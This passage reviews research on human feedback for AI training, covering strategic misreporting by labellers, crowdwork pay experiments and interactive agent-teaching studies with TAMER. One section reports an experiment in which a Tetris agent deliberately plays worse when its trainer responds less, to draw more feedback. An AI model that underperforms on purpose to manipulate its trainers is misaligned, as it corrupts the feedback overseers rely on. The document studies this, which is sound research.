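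To get around this, they assume that the model's features can vary independently, so that it can become warmer without becoming less brief. Their method estimates each labeller's weights separately and takes the median weight for each feature. It then chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable weights consistent with the data. Because the method uses medians, a labeller who lies about a feature's weight can only move the median away from the weight they want.

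The method is approximately strategyproof, because estimation errors leave a small incentive to lie. With d features and n labels from each person, the most anyone can gain by lying is roughly proportional to √(d/n), so four times as many labels halves that maximum. The comparisons must also cover every kind of behaviour that a lie might produce, including bad behaviour that the trainer would otherwise have no reason to ask about.

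The upper limit on the lost benefit has two parts, roughly proportional to

√(d/k) and k√(d/n)

Going from 25 labellers to 100 halves the first part but quadruples the second. To keep the second part unchanged, each labeller must supply 16 times as many labels, so the total rises 64-fold. These are guaranteed upper bounds, so actual losses may be much smaller. The assumption about features is a bigger worry, because the proof doesn't cover trade-offs between them, and a chatbot's answer usually can't become more detailed without becoming longer.

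### Misreporting with plain choices

Labellers can also gain by lying when their labels don't record how strongly they prefer an answer. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) study "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a person's judgement but isn't available to the reward model, such as the labeller's identity. They prove that when a developer pools people's choices, the reward model ranks answers by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each answer by the average share of comparisons it wins. Voters can often manipulate a Borda count by ranking a strong rival to their favourite below an answer they think is worse.

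Suppose three labellers prefer A to B, two prefer B to A, and all five rank C last. Each answer's score below is the average share of comparisons it wins against the other two.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone is honest | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| B's two supporters place C above A | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.2 |
| A's three supporters also place C above B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

B's supporters win by pretending that C is better than A. If A's supporters also pretend that C is better than B, A wins again, but the reward model now ranks C above B, although all five people think C is worse.

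Hidden context also causes problems when everyone is honest. In another of the paper's examples, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom have high incomes. These high-income customers would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for poorer students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. Suppose mentioning the grant benefits each of the 20% of customers who need the information by 10 points and harms each of the others by 1 point. The average benefit is 1.2 points, but 80% of customers would vote against mentioning the grant. Taking the median wouldn't help, because the median customer is also against it.

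Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a reward model that estimates a range of scores for each answer, which can reveal where hidden context matters. Presumably the model can't distinguish liars from an honest minority with unusual needs, since both would widen the range.

Ordinary RLHF may be less open to manipulation than the Borda result suggests. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, prove that RLHF becomes strategyproof if labellers always choose the answer they prefer, with no randomness in their choices. The trained model then behaves, on average, as if it drew a labeller at random for each question and gave the answer that person would choose, so a lie would change the result only when the liar was the labeller drawn. The proof assumes that people's preferences are weighted sums of known features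 and that the model faces the same mix of questions in training and in use.

The two results differ mainly in how the model uses its scores. In the proof by Wojtowicz and colleagues, the model gives each answer with a probability that reflects the votes, so a 60-to-40 split produces both answers. In the Borda analysis, the model always gives the highest-scoring answer, which gives voters a reason to underrate a rival answer. RLHF trains a model towards high scores, so in practice it probably lies between the two, and closer to the Borda case the harder the developer trains the model.

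The random-labeller behaviour also does not reflect how strongly people feel. In theory, the resulting loss of benefit can be unlimited when a few people care intensely about something that the majority mildly opposes. Wojtowicz and colleagues found that only a limited fraction of the possible benefit was lost in real choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers.

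### Labellers who want influence

Some mechanisms reward labellers for being right. *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning* (Hao and Duan, 2024) proposes one in which each labeller reports the probability that one answer is better than another. The system later learns which was better and reduces each labeller's weight in proportion to the square of their error. A labeller who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a squared error of 0.24 if they report 0.6 and 0.40 if they report 1, so they expect to keep the most weight by reporting honestly. Over many rounds, the system's average error approaches that of the most accurate labeller, which may never happen if the system weights all labellers equally.

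Weighting labellers by accuracy encourages honesty only if the formula is right. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) gives an example in which a labeller's weight is 1 if their report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. A labeller who honestly reports 0.6 has an expected weight of 0.3, but could raise it to 0.6 by reporting 0.8.

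These labellers are assumed to want weight for its own sake and not to care how the model turns out. That assumption fits people who want pay or status better than people with a stake. A user who wanted to steer the model could answer honestly for months to build up weight, then use it on the few questions they cared about. The mechanism also works only if the truth eventually becomes known. That is possible for traffic reports, which road sensors can confirm, but Hao and Duan acknowledge that ordinary crowdwork has no such check.

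### What a labeller needs to know

In the models, labellers can generally find the best lie, which can take a lot of knowledge. In the brevity example, the labeller has to know which styles are possible, what the other person wants and how the trainer combines their labels. B's supporters need to know that A is the main rival. The fifth user only has to suspect that the others want a less formal model, but if the others actually want 9, reporting 10 gives the fifth user a worse result.

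Most ChatGPT users know none of this. In a pool of 100,000 ratings, changing a 7 to a 10 raises the average by only 0.00003. But clicking 10 takes no more effort than clicking 7, so even a slight wish to influence the model could be enough to make someone exaggerate. Large pools therefore discourage effort more than they discourage exaggeration. It takes experiments to find out whether people behave this way.

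The models also assume each labeller has a true preference to report or hide. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that many annotation answers express no genuine preference. If someone would choose differently tomorrow for no particular reason, it makes little sense to ask whether today's choice was honest, and a method that estimates each labeller's personal weights has nothing stable to estimate.

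### Annotators with no stake

Cai and Li observe that most research on honest feedback assumes contracted professional annotators. But these annotators have the least reason to steer the model, and even a small bonus for honest answers could outweigh a mild personal opinion.

Paid annotators have an incentive to please whoever checks their work. Suppose an annotator prefers answer A but thinks there is a 70% chance that the reviewer prefers B. If each match with the reviewer earns $0.50, choosing A is worth $0.15 on average and choosing B is worth $0.35. The annotator will choose B, and the developer will record a preference that the annotator doesn't have. This is harmless if the reviewer is applying the developer's instructions correctly. But if the developer wanted the annotator's independent opinion, it gets a guess about the reviewer's opinion instead.

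Replacing the reviewer with other annotators doesn't remove the problem. Hao and Duan show that when a system estimates reliability from agreement among labellers, labellers can increase the weight given to their answers by siding with the majority. Taking the median encourages honesty in people who care about the result, but not in people who only want the system to select their report. In Hao and Duan's 2024 model of the second case, everyone may settle on the same number whether or not anyone believes it.

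Bayesian truth serum is meant to solve this by asking annotators for their own answer and for a prediction of how many others will give each answer. It pays more for answers that turn out to be more common than people predicted. Someone with a minority opinion can then earn a bonus by stating it, because they have reason to think that others underestimate how many people share it. In theory, honest answers earn the most on average when the group is large and the others are honest too. But annotators would have to trust a payment rule that few of them could work out for themselves.

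## Experiments that vary pay and compare paid workers with volunteers

In the economic models, people do whatever their pay rewards, so someone paid per label would rush and someone paid by the hour would work slowly. Researchers have tested such predictions on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for short online tasks, usually with work that has known answers so that they could measure quality. One of these experiments is especially useful here because the researchers paid people in three different ways for work that volunteers had already done for free.

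### Searching for planets with and without pay

Planet Hunters is a website where volunteers look for planets in data from the Kepler space telescope, which measured the brightness of more than 160,000 stars about every half hour. When a planet passes in front of its star, the star looks slightly dimmer for some hours, and the graph of its brightness dips. A planet like Jupiter would dim the Sun by about 1%, and one like the Earth by 0.01%. Stars also vary in brightness on their own, so it is easy to miss a shallow dip or to see one that isn't there.

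In *Volunteering vs. Work for Pay*, Mao, Kamar and colleagues (2013) gave the same graphs to workers on Mechanical Turk. Each graph covered about 35 days, and the workers drew a box around anything that looked like a dip. The Planet Hunters team had planted up to six artificial dips in each of 250 graphs, which served as the known answers. Another 750 graphs contained no known dips.

The experiment measured accuracy by precision, the share of a person's marks that fall on real dips, and recall, the share of the real dips that the person marks. If a graph has four dips and a person makes five marks, three of them on different dips, precision is 3/5, or 0.6, and recall is 3/4, or 0.75. Someone who marks everything will have high recall and low precision, while someone who marks only the obvious dips will have the reverse.

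Mao and colleagues randomly assigned the workers to earn a fixed sum per graph, per mark or per minute. None of these payments depended on accuracy, so a selfish worker could easily cheat by clicking through the graphs without looking when paid per graph, marking every wobble when paid per mark, or doing nothing when paid per minute. To limit this, the software kept each graph on screen for at least five seconds, allowed no more than eight marks on it and ended the session after three minutes of inactivity. Workers could do as many graphs as they liked, up to 200 graphs or an hour of work.

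In a pilot, Mao and colleagues set the rates so that anyone who behaved like a typical volunteer would earn $4.80 an hour, whether paid per mark, per graph or by time. But the paid workers worked much faster than volunteers, and those paid per mark made 1.96 marks per graph, compared with 1.44 for workers paid per graph, 1.45 for workers paid by time and 1.25 for volunteers. Workers paid per mark earned about $11 an hour on average, and some earned more than $30. On their forums, workers compared their earnings and wondered why some of them found the job so lucrative.

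The extra marks may have been honest. Mao and colleagues had suggested beforehand that people who earn money for each dip may sincerely see more dips when a graph is ambiguous. This matters for preference data too, because close comparisons leave as much room for payment to bias people's judgement without their noticing.

### The same wage paid in three ways

Pilot workers paid by different methods also earned different amounts, so Mao and colleagues repeated the experiment with lower rates per mark and per graph. They also asked participants not to discuss the job. The 356 new workers examined more than 17,000 graphs. Pay per mark and pay by time both came to $4.80 an hour, and pay per graph came to $5.58.

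| | Precision | Recall | Seconds per graph | Marks per graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | 0.656 | 0.518 | not comparable | 1.25 |
| Pay per mark | 0.635 | 0.485 | 28.0 | 1.90 |
| Pay per graph | 0.660 | 0.454 | 21.4 | 1.38 |
| Pay by time | 0.713 | 0.497 | 34.7 | 1.35 |

Workers paid by time were the most accurate of the paid groups on both measures, and they spent over 60% longer on each graph than workers paid per graph. They were idle for 15% of the session, compared with 10% in the other groups, but even excluding idle time they spent about 50% longer looking at each graph. The model of a purely selfish worker roughly predicts the effect of piece rates but is badly wrong about hourly pay, since most workers paid by time kept working when they could have earned the same for much less effort.

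At these rates, the more careful work done under pay by time cost about $46 per 1,000 graphs, compared with $33 under pay per graph. Paying per graph would let a developer have 40% more graphs examined for the same budget, though slightly less accurately. Mao and colleagues consider this choice useful because speed matters more than accuracy in some projects.

The precision figure for pay per mark probably understates the harm from paying that way. If 63.5% of all their marks had been correct, workers paid per mark would have made about 25% more correct marks per graph than workers paid by time, yet they found a slightly smaller share of the dips. Most likely, the precision figures cover only the graphs with planted dips, and many of the extra marks were on graphs with no dips.

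The differences between the groups also depended on how hard the dips were to see. The easiest dips were about five times as deep as the star's usual flicker, and the hardest were barely deeper than the flicker. On the easiest graphs, workers paid by time found the most dips, and volunteers had lower precision than workers paid by time or per graph. On the hardest graphs, volunteers had higher precision than workers paid per graph or per mark. Volunteers and workers paid per mark also found the most dips on these graphs, perhaps because people who mark anything doubtful catch some faint dips by luck. Workers paid per graph found by far the fewest.

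Paying a fixed sum per item, the standard arrangement on Mechanical Turk, therefore worked worst on the items that needed the most thought. If the same holds for comparing chatbot answers, this kind of pay will do little damage when one answer is obviously better, but much more when the choice is close.

Mao and colleagues also asked the workers why they had stopped. Many had been interrupted or had reached the experiment's limits, and very few said they had reached a target for time or earnings. A surprising number stopped because they doubted the quality of their own work. One wrote, "I wasn't sure if I was doing a good job or not." Some were protecting themselves, because customers on Mechanical Turk can reject finished work. The worker then loses the payment and their approval rating falls, which can shut them out of other jobs. Others seemed unwilling to submit bad data. Both motives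 made people more careful, even though the experiment never paid for accuracy.

### Why the volunteers are hard to compare

The volunteers found a larger share of the dips than any paid group, but only two percentage points more than workers paid by time, who had clearly higher precision. It is hard to say from these figures which of the two groups did better.

Even this comparison is shaky, because nobody assigned people at random to be volunteers. The volunteers came to Planet Hunters because they liked astronomy. Some belonged to a community of keen amateurs who wrote their own software to analyse the data, while many others visited once and never came back. That mixture might explain why the volunteers were relatively careless with easy graphs and good at hard ones. The paid workers had only a short tutorial. If the astronomy enthusiasts had been paid $4.80 an hour and the Mechanical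 Turk workers nothing, the results might have looked very different, partly because most of the Mechanical Turk workers would have left.

The volunteers also used a different version of the website, with a different tutorial and a different tool for marking dips. Earlier tests had found that the two tools gave similar results, but Mao and colleagues used a stricter measure of accuracy than those tests did. The volunteers' version also asked registered users extra questions about each graph, so their average of about 50 seconds per graph can't be compared with the paid workers' times.

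The volunteers also had little stake in the result. They might have enjoyed helping to discover a planet, but missing a dip in a star's brightness would have had no later consequences for them. The experiment is therefore better evidence about interest in a subject than about having something to lose.

Self-selection can also distort comparisons between pay schemes. In *Asymmetric Information in Wage Contracts*, Herbst (2025) ran an online experiment in which data-entry workers chose between a piece rate and a fixed wage set at random. Herbst found both moral hazard (the fixed wage affected how hard people worked) and adverse selection (it affected which people took it). A company that moved its annotators from piece rates to hourly pay might therefore see quality change partly because different people had applied. Random assignment, as in the planet experiment, largely avoids this problem.

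### Paying more for the same work

In an influential early experiment, Mason and Watts (2009) had Mechanical Turk workers put images in order and find words in a jumble of letters, and varied the pay per task. Better-paid workers completed more tasks but did them no better. When asked what fair pay would have been, workers who had received more named higher figures, so higher pay seems to have raised their idea of what the work was worth instead of making them feel well paid.

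Yin, Chen and Sun (2013), in *The Effects of Performance-Contingent Financial Incentives in Online Labor Markets*, find this unsurprising because a fixed sum per task rewards finishing quickly, whatever the sum is. But Mason and Watts found that a quota, which pays only after the worker completes a whole bundle of tasks, produced better work for less money than payment for each piece.

Yin and colleagues tested whether the size of a bonus for good work affected workers' quality or effort. In one experiment, workers had three minutes to click a moving target more than 400 times. In the other, they had to find all five differences between two pictures. Each worker did the same kind of task twice, for a base payment of one cent each time plus a bonus of 4, 8, 16 or 32 cents for success. When the bonus stayed the same for both rounds, its size made no detectable difference to quality or effort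 in either experiment.

Changing the bonus between rounds did affect performance. Workers whose bonus rose from 4 cents to 32 improved by 49 more clicks, or 0.3 more differences in the picture task, than workers whose bonus stayed at 4 cents. Workers whose bonus fell from 32 cents to 4 did worse than those who stayed at 32 cents, by 64 clicks or 0.76 differences. Yin and colleagues conclude that the first payment sets people's idea of a fair rate, and that people respond to later payments by comparing them with it. They analysed only workers who could correctly say whether the bonus had changed, so the effect may be smaller for people who are less attentive to their pay. Still, a company that recruits annotators at a generous rate and later cuts it could get worse labels than one that paid the lower rate from the start.

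### When bonuses work

*Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (Ho, Suri and colleagues, 2015) is the most thorough attempt to explain these mixed results. The researchers paid 1,000 workers a base rate of $0.50 to proofread an article with 20 spelling mistakes added to it. Some workers were offered nothing more. Others were promised an extra $1 however well they did, and a third group could earn the extra $1 by finding at least 75% as many mistakes as other workers had found.

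Workers who could earn the bonus found 1.3 more mistakes on average than those with no bonus. Workers who got the extra dollar unconditionally did too, which appears to contradict Mason and Watts. But the conditional bonus was cheaper, since about half of the workers did not earn it and the average payment was $0.97 instead of $1.50.

Ho and colleagues suspected that an unconditional $1 bonus made workers proofread more carefully because the workers thought they could lose it if the customer rejected their work as poor. To test this, they promised half of the workers their base payment if they found just one mistake, and there was one in the first three lines. Among workers with no bonus, those given this promise found 1.5 fewer mistakes, so the threat of rejection improved quality about as much as a $1 bonus did. The promise had a similar effect on workers with the unconditional bonus and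 no clear effect on those who already had a target to reach.

This also suggests an explanation for the disagreement with Mason and Watts. If workers already know how good their work has to be, or the task is so easy that everybody does it well, higher pay gives them no reason to do better. The proofreaders did not know what would count as good enough, and higher pay gave them more to lose by guessing wrong. They also had only one article each, so they couldn't earn more by hurrying to the next one.

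In further experiments with the same task, a bonus of $0.05 had no noticeable effect, while bonuses of $0.50 and $1 helped about equally. The results of Yin and colleagues fit this pattern. Their smallest bonus was four times the base payment and they had no group without a bonus, so their workers may already have been trying as hard as they were going to.

The pass mark mattered less, and thresholds of 25% and 75% produced similar improvements. But when Ho and colleagues required workers to find every mistake that others had found, the improvement was no longer clear, possibly because some people gave up. The wording of the target also mattered. There were 20 mistakes, so 25% of the total was 5, but workers who had to find "at least 5" found 1.9 fewer than workers who had to find 25%. Those given the percentage did not know the total, and Ho and colleagues suggest that they may have aimed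 high to be safe. A developer who hides gold questions among ordinary ones may benefit from the same uncertainty.

These effects are modest. The 1.3-mistake improvement from the conditional bonus was barely statistically significant, but Ho and colleagues found a similar improvement when they repeated the comparison with new workers.

A later proofreading experiment gives a better idea of how quickly the benefit of higher pay runs out. The researchers recruited 500 workers, half in the United States and half in India, and offered each one a different combination of payments. Workers earned a base payment for finding at least a quarter of ten spelling mistakes and a bonus for finding at least three quarters. Both amounts were drawn at random from between $0.10 and $1.00. A model fitted to the 346 submissions gave these estimates of the chance that a worker would earn the bonus:

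| | Bonus of $0.10 | Bonus of $1.00 |
|---|---|---|
| US workers, base payment of $0.10 | 0.21 | 0.36 |
| US workers, base payment of $1.00 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Indian workers, base payment of $0.10 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Indian workers, base payment of $1.00 | 0.18 | 0.22 |

A large bonus made a difference to people with a low base payment but very little to people with a high one. With the best mix of base payment and bonus, the benefit levelled off once the average payment reached about $0.30 for the US workers and $0.60 for the Indian workers. Even at the highest rates, most people failed to earn the bonus. Some of the apparent effect of pay may come from who chose to take part. In a follow-up that made six fixed offers to 100 workers each, only 20 of the US workers with the lowest offer submitted anything, compared with 52 and 39 for the two higher offers.

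### Tasks where more effort doesn't help

Bonuses can improve work only if trying harder improves it. Camerer and Hogarth reached this conclusion in 1999 from 74 papers on laboratory experiments with payment for performance, and Ho and colleagues later tested it on Mechanical Turk with three more tasks.

In the first, workers judged whether the images in each of 20 pairs were identical. They did better with a $1 bonus for getting 80% right than with a flat payment of either $0.50 or $1.50. Spending more time seemed to help in both this task and the proofreading task. Without a bonus, each extra minute was associated with 0.17 more correct pairs here and 0.42 more spelling mistakes found in proofreading.

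The other two tasks were transcribing handwriting and transcribing short recordings of people with heavy accents. In both, workers who spent longer did no better, and bonuses made no clear difference. The handwriting was mostly easy, and workers averaged 95% accuracy without any bonus, so they had little room to improve. In the recordings, workers got only 75% of the words right. Bonuses of $1 for reaching 80%, 85% or 90% did not raise that figure, probably because a bonus doesn't help someone make out a word in an unfamiliar accent.

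Ho and colleagues recommend that anyone considering a bonus first run a small trial at a flat rate to see whether people who take longer do better. The trial isn't conclusive, because conscientious people may both take longer and be more accurate for other reasons, but it costs much less than paying everyone bonuses to find out.

Comparing two chatbot answers can resemble any of these tasks. If one answer contains a false date in its fourth paragraph, the job is like proofreading, and a bonus should help. If both answers are about contract law and the annotator has never studied it, the job is like transcribing an accent, at least when the annotator can't look anything up. If the difference is obvious, the job is like reading easy handwriting, because almost everyone gets it right for the flat rate. Comparing the poems from earlier is like none of these tasks, since reading more carefully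 may make an annotator's opinion firmer but no more correct.

### Rewards, penalties and other people's answers

Harris (2011) studied judgements closer to those recorded in preference data. Workers used a five-point scale to rate how well job applications matched a job description, and the experiment compared their ratings with those of an experienced recruiter. Some workers earned extra for agreeing with the recruiter and others lost money for disagreeing. Both incentives improved accuracy, and rewards worked best. But accuracy meant agreement with one expert, so a worker could also have earned the money by learning to guess what a recruiter would say. That would suit a company that wants its own standards applied, but it would be less useful to one that wants to know what the workers themselves think.

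*Designing Incentives for Inexpert Human Raters* (Shaw, Horton and Chen, 2011) compared the widest range of schemes. Workers classified the content of a website under 14 financial, social and mixed incentives. Only two schemes clearly improved accuracy, and both made a worker's pay depend on other workers' answers. One fined workers who disagreed with the others, and the other paid workers according to how well they predicted the others' answers, much like Bayesian truth serum. Ordinary bonuses for correct answers did little. Ho and colleagues thought this was because the bonuses were too small, adding only $0.03 to a base payment of $0.30.

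Harris therefore disagrees with Shaw and colleagues about whether rewards or penalties work better, and their tasks and payments differ so much that there is no good way to settle it. Shaw and colleagues' result also can't be applied directly to matters of taste, such as choosing between two poems, because thinking about other people's answers would draw attention to the popular poem. When people classify the objective content of a website, thinking about others' answers draws attention to the correct one, because the majority is usually right.

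### Money and the wish to do good work

None of these experiments provides much evidence about people who would have done the work properly without pay, and money might make such people less careful. In an experiment by Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), students answered 50 questions from IQ tests. Those offered a large enough bonus for correct answers scored better than those offered none, but those offered a very small bonus scored worse. A common explanation is that students normally try because they want to do well, but a small bonus makes them see the test as badly paid work. Psychologists still disagree about how general this effect is. If it applies to AI feedback, a company that offered users a cent per rating might get worse ratings than if it offered nothing.

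Telling people that their work is useful costs no money and may lead them to do more of it, though it may not make them more accurate. In one experiment, about 2,500 Mechanical Turk workers labelled medical images. Those who were told that they were marking tumour cells to help researchers were more likely to take part and labelled more images than those who were told nothing about the purpose, but their labels were not measurably better. However, Rogstadius and colleagues (2011) found that workers were more accurate when they believed they were working for a charity rather than a company. Many annotators of AI models, like Katya at Mercor, don't know the purpose of their work either.

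### Volunteers and paid workers on a matter of taste

Almost every experiment on pay uses tasks with checkable answers. *Pay Rates and Subject Performance in Social Science Experiments* warns researchers about this, because in all the studies where higher pay improved work, the work could be marked objectively.

Ye, Reinecke and Robert (2017), in *Personalized Feedback Versus Money*, avoided the problem by checking how consistent each participant's ratings were. Participants saw 30 screenshots of websites for half a second each and rated their attractiveness on a nine-point scale, then rated the same 30 again in a different order. The nearly 30,000 volunteers came from LabintheWild, a site where people take part in experiments to learn something about themselves, in this case how their taste compared with other people's. Mechanical Turk workers did the same task for $0.80.

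The volunteers' two ratings of a website differed by 0.85 points on average, compared with 0.95 for 53 ordinary paid workers. The difference is small, and the evidence for it is weaker than it looks because the statistical test treated each person's 30 ratings as if they came from 30 different people. Paid workers with at least 1,000 completed tasks and an approval rating above 98% were about as consistent as the volunteers, with an average difference of 0.86.

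These volunteers, unlike the planet hunters, had a personal reason to answer honestly, since careless ratings would have given them a meaningless description of their own taste. They had a stake in the immediate result, much like a ChatGPT user who wants a good answer to a question. Ye and colleagues expected ordinary paid workers to become more consistent if they were promised the same description, but the promise made no significant difference, and the average gap was slightly larger, at 1.01. The volunteers' small advantage may therefore have come from the kind of people who visit LabintheWild and not from what the site offered them. Choosing paid workers with good records did eliminate the volunteers' advantage.

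## Experiments in which people teach a learning system

In teaching experiments, a person's feedback changes how a machine behaves, often while the person watches. The people who marked dips in starlight or rated websites never saw their answers change anything. Researchers can therefore use teaching experiments to test what happens when people know they are teaching, or when they gain something if the machine does well.

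### Training an agent with reward and punishment

Many of these experiments use TAMER, a method in which a person watches a program, called the agent, perform a task and presses keys to reward or punish its moves. Knox and Stone (2008) tested it on Tetris, a game in which the player fits falling pieces together to complete rows, which then disappear. Their agent cleared an average of more than 50 rows by its third game, learning about ten times faster than the best programs that taught themselves.

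To choose where to put each piece, the Tetris agent describes every possible placement with 46 numbers, such as the change in the height of each column and in the number of holes. It multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to predict how much the trainer will like the placement, then chooses the placement with the highest prediction. The trainer presses one key to approve or another to disapprove, and can press several times for emphasis, which gives a score between −4 and 4. If the agent predicted 1 and the trainer gives 3, the agent adjusts its weights to bring the prediction closer to 3.

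TAMER's prediction of the trainer's reaction serves the same purpose as the reward model in RLHF. A program that learns from the game's points has to work out which early moves led to points much later. TAMER considers only the trainer's immediate reaction to each move, because a trainer who sees a hole appear already knows it will cause trouble and presses the key accordingly.

### Knowing that the agent is learning

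In *How humans teach agents*, Knox, Glass and colleagues (2012) tested whether people give different feedback when they know they are teaching. They told 27 students that a Tetris agent would learn from their feedback. Another 30 thought they were critiquing a recording, but their agents were also learning from their feedback.

The researchers disagreed about what would happen. Their main prediction was that people who knew they were teaching would stop making an effort once the agent played reasonably well. If so, developers might have to deceive trainers to get enough feedback. The rival prediction was that teachers would pay more attention than critics and train better agents.

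The two groups of students didn't differ significantly in how often they gave feedback or in how well their agents played. Knox and colleagues counted how often the students gave feedback in each block of 80 moves. After each block, they also saved a copy of the agent and had it play 20 games without further learning. Because a small experiment can easily miss a real difference, they also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under "no difference" and under a range of possible differences. On both measures, the data were more than four times as likely under "no difference".

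Knox and colleagues suggest that either the role hardly affected the students' feedback or TAMER could cope with whatever differences it made. The design also made a difference between the groups unlikely, because the instructions told students to press a key when the agent made a good or bad move, and both groups did so very often. The teachers had almost no stake in the result, since none of them would ever need a Tetris player. The experiment shows that being told "you are the teacher" does little on its own, but it didn't test how people behave when they have something to lose.

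People can behave differently when they believe they are teaching an AI about values. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and neither player gets anything if the other rejects the offer. *Humans change their own behavior when training AI* describes five experiments with this game at Washington University in St. Louis, each with roughly 200 to 300 people and payouts of $1 to $6. Players who thought they were training an AI were more likely to insist on a fair share, even when it cost them money. They continued to do so after the researchers told them that their decisions were no longer training anything.

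The result probably differs from Tetris because a bad placement is bad whether or not anyone is learning from it, so teachers and critics press the same key. But someone might accept $1 for themselves and still not want an AI to learn that $1 is a fair offer. A developer who used these choices to learn what people normally accept would get the wrong answer.

### An agent that misbehaves when its trainer stops responding

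In a further experiment with 79 students, Knox and colleagues tested whether an agent could attract more feedback by playing badly. For 30 students, the agent tracked how often the trainer had responded to its recent moves and chose worse moves when that rate fell. The rate was weighted so heavily toward the latest moves that if a trainer who had responded every time skipped one, it dropped from 1 to about 0.2. Another 19 students trained an agent that always made the move it rated highest. The remaining 30 trained agents that played badly according to another trainer's record, so the researchers could separate the effect of reacting to a drop in feedback from the effect of playing badly in general.

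The researchers expected people to give more feedback when an agent misbehaved, and expected more feedback to produce better agents. In the full sample, the groups gave feedback about equally often, and the agents that always performed as well as they could learned significantly better than the agents in either of the other groups.

Knox and colleagues then looked only at trainers whose agents regularly cleared more than 10 rows, because deliberate mistakes don't stand out when an agent plays badly anyway. Among these, the 10 whose agents reacted to neglect gave more feedback than the 16 whose agents always did their best, but the difference was only marginally significant (p < 0.1). The evidence is weak because the subgroup was small and the researchers chose it by its results.

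Knox and colleagues offer two explanations for the poorer learning. Feedback on bad moves may mostly teach the agent to tell mediocre moves from terrible ones, when it needs to distinguish between the best few. Or the trainers may have become frustrated and given worse feedback. To find out, they suggest replacing all the trainers' feedback with scores from one fixed formula and training the agents again. If the agents that misbehaved still learned worse, their moves would be the cause.

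### Showing trainers the results

A trainer who can't see whether the agent is improving has little reason to continue. For *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (2015), Li, Whiteson and colleagues let 51 volunteers from around the world train a Tetris agent at home as often as they liked for a week. One group saw only the game. A second group also saw a bar chart of the rows the agent had cleared in each game so far. A third group saw a similar chart of how uncertain the agent was about each move.

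| Display | Trainers | Training time, relative to game only | Feedback, relative to game only | Rows cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game only | 16 | 1 | 1 | 927 |
| Game and past scores | 16 | 2.2 | 1.7 | 1,242 |
| Game and uncertainty | 19 | 1.3 | 3.9 | 645 |

People who saw the scores trained for longer and produced better agents. Those who saw the uncertainty gave by far the most feedback but produced the worst agents. The differences in feedback were statistically significant, but the differences in rows cleared were not (p = 0.27 for the scores and 0.24 for the uncertainty), so the agents' ranking could be due to chance.

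The way the display calculated uncertainty suggests why it might have done harm. It measured how far the current position was from the three most similar positions that had already received feedback, and took a weighted average:

U = 0.55·d1 + 0.30·d2 + 0.15·d3

If the three distances are 10, 20 and 30, the uncertainty is 16. When the trainer presses a key, the current position counts as one with feedback, so the distances become 0, 10 and 20 and the uncertainty drops to 6. It drops by the same amount whether the trainer approves or disapproves, and whether or not they are right, so a trainer who wants to see the bar shrink can press either key at random.

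Li and colleagues tested this explanation with a simulation. They took the feedback from people who saw only the game and added random approval or disapproval to some of the moves that had received no response. When they added it to 25% of those moves, the simulated agents ended up about as bad and as certain as the real agents in the uncertainty group. After the first 400 moves, adding it to 50% of them matched the group's uncertainty better, which suggests that people pressed keys more carelessly once the agent had stopped improving. The simulation shows that random key presses would be enough to explain the result, though it doesn't prove that anyone pressed keys at random.

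Li and colleagues summarize their findings with the management saying "you get what you measure." The planet hunters paid per mark made more marks, and unpaid people in Li and colleagues' study responded in much the same way to a bar on a screen. A chatbot company that thanked users for the number of ratings they gave could expect a similar result.

Comparing trainers with one another might motivate them more. *Social interaction for efficient agent learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 85 participants in which a leaderboard of everyone's agents substantially increased engagement and improved the agents' performance. Messages telling trainers how their agent compared with the others led them to train for longer and improved the agents further.

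The effect was much smaller in a larger experiment. Li, Hung and Whiteson (2015), in *A Large-Scale Study of Agents Learning from Human Reward*, had 561 visitors to the NEMO science museum in Amsterdam, 352 of them children, train an agent to play a version of Super Mario. Everyone saw their own agent's scores, and some also saw the ranks and scores of the rest of their group, usually family or close friends. Those who saw the rankings gave slightly more feedback (p = 0.05). Their agents did very slightly better, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.30). Since everyone saw their own scores, the experiment shows only that adding competition to those scores has little effect. Visitors also had much less time than people training at home for a week, so a leaderboard had less opportunity to keep them training.

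### Feedback that depends on what the learner did before

TAMER treats feedback as a fixed judgment of a move, so the same move should always get the same score. MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, showed that people don't judge this way. They asked workers on Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square by the shortest route that avoided some green squares. After each step, the worker set a slider anywhere from −50, for a mild electric shock, to 50, for praise and treats.

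The dog's moves were fixed in advance. In the first two rounds, it either walked straight through the green squares, took an unnecessarily long detour around them, or took the best route. In the third round, every dog took the detour. Workers therefore judged the same first step after seeing different earlier behaviour.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles what reinforcement learning researchers call the advantage of a move:

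Advantage = value of this move − average value of the learner's usual moves

Suppose walking through the green squares is worth 0, the detour 6 and the best route 10. The detour's advantage then depends on what the dog usually does.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Advantage of the detour | Workers' average feedback on its first step |
|---|---|---|
| Walked through the green squares | 6 | 9.8 |
| Took the detour | 0 | −18.3 |
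| Took the best route | −4 | −10.8 |

Workers tended to praise the detour when it was an improvement and punish it when it was not. In the one case the formula gets wrong, it predicts neither praise nor punishment for a dog that simply repeats the detour, but workers gave that dog the harshest feedback. Perhaps they were annoyed that the dog had ignored them for two rounds. People seem to compare a learner with both what it did before and what they think it should have learned by now.

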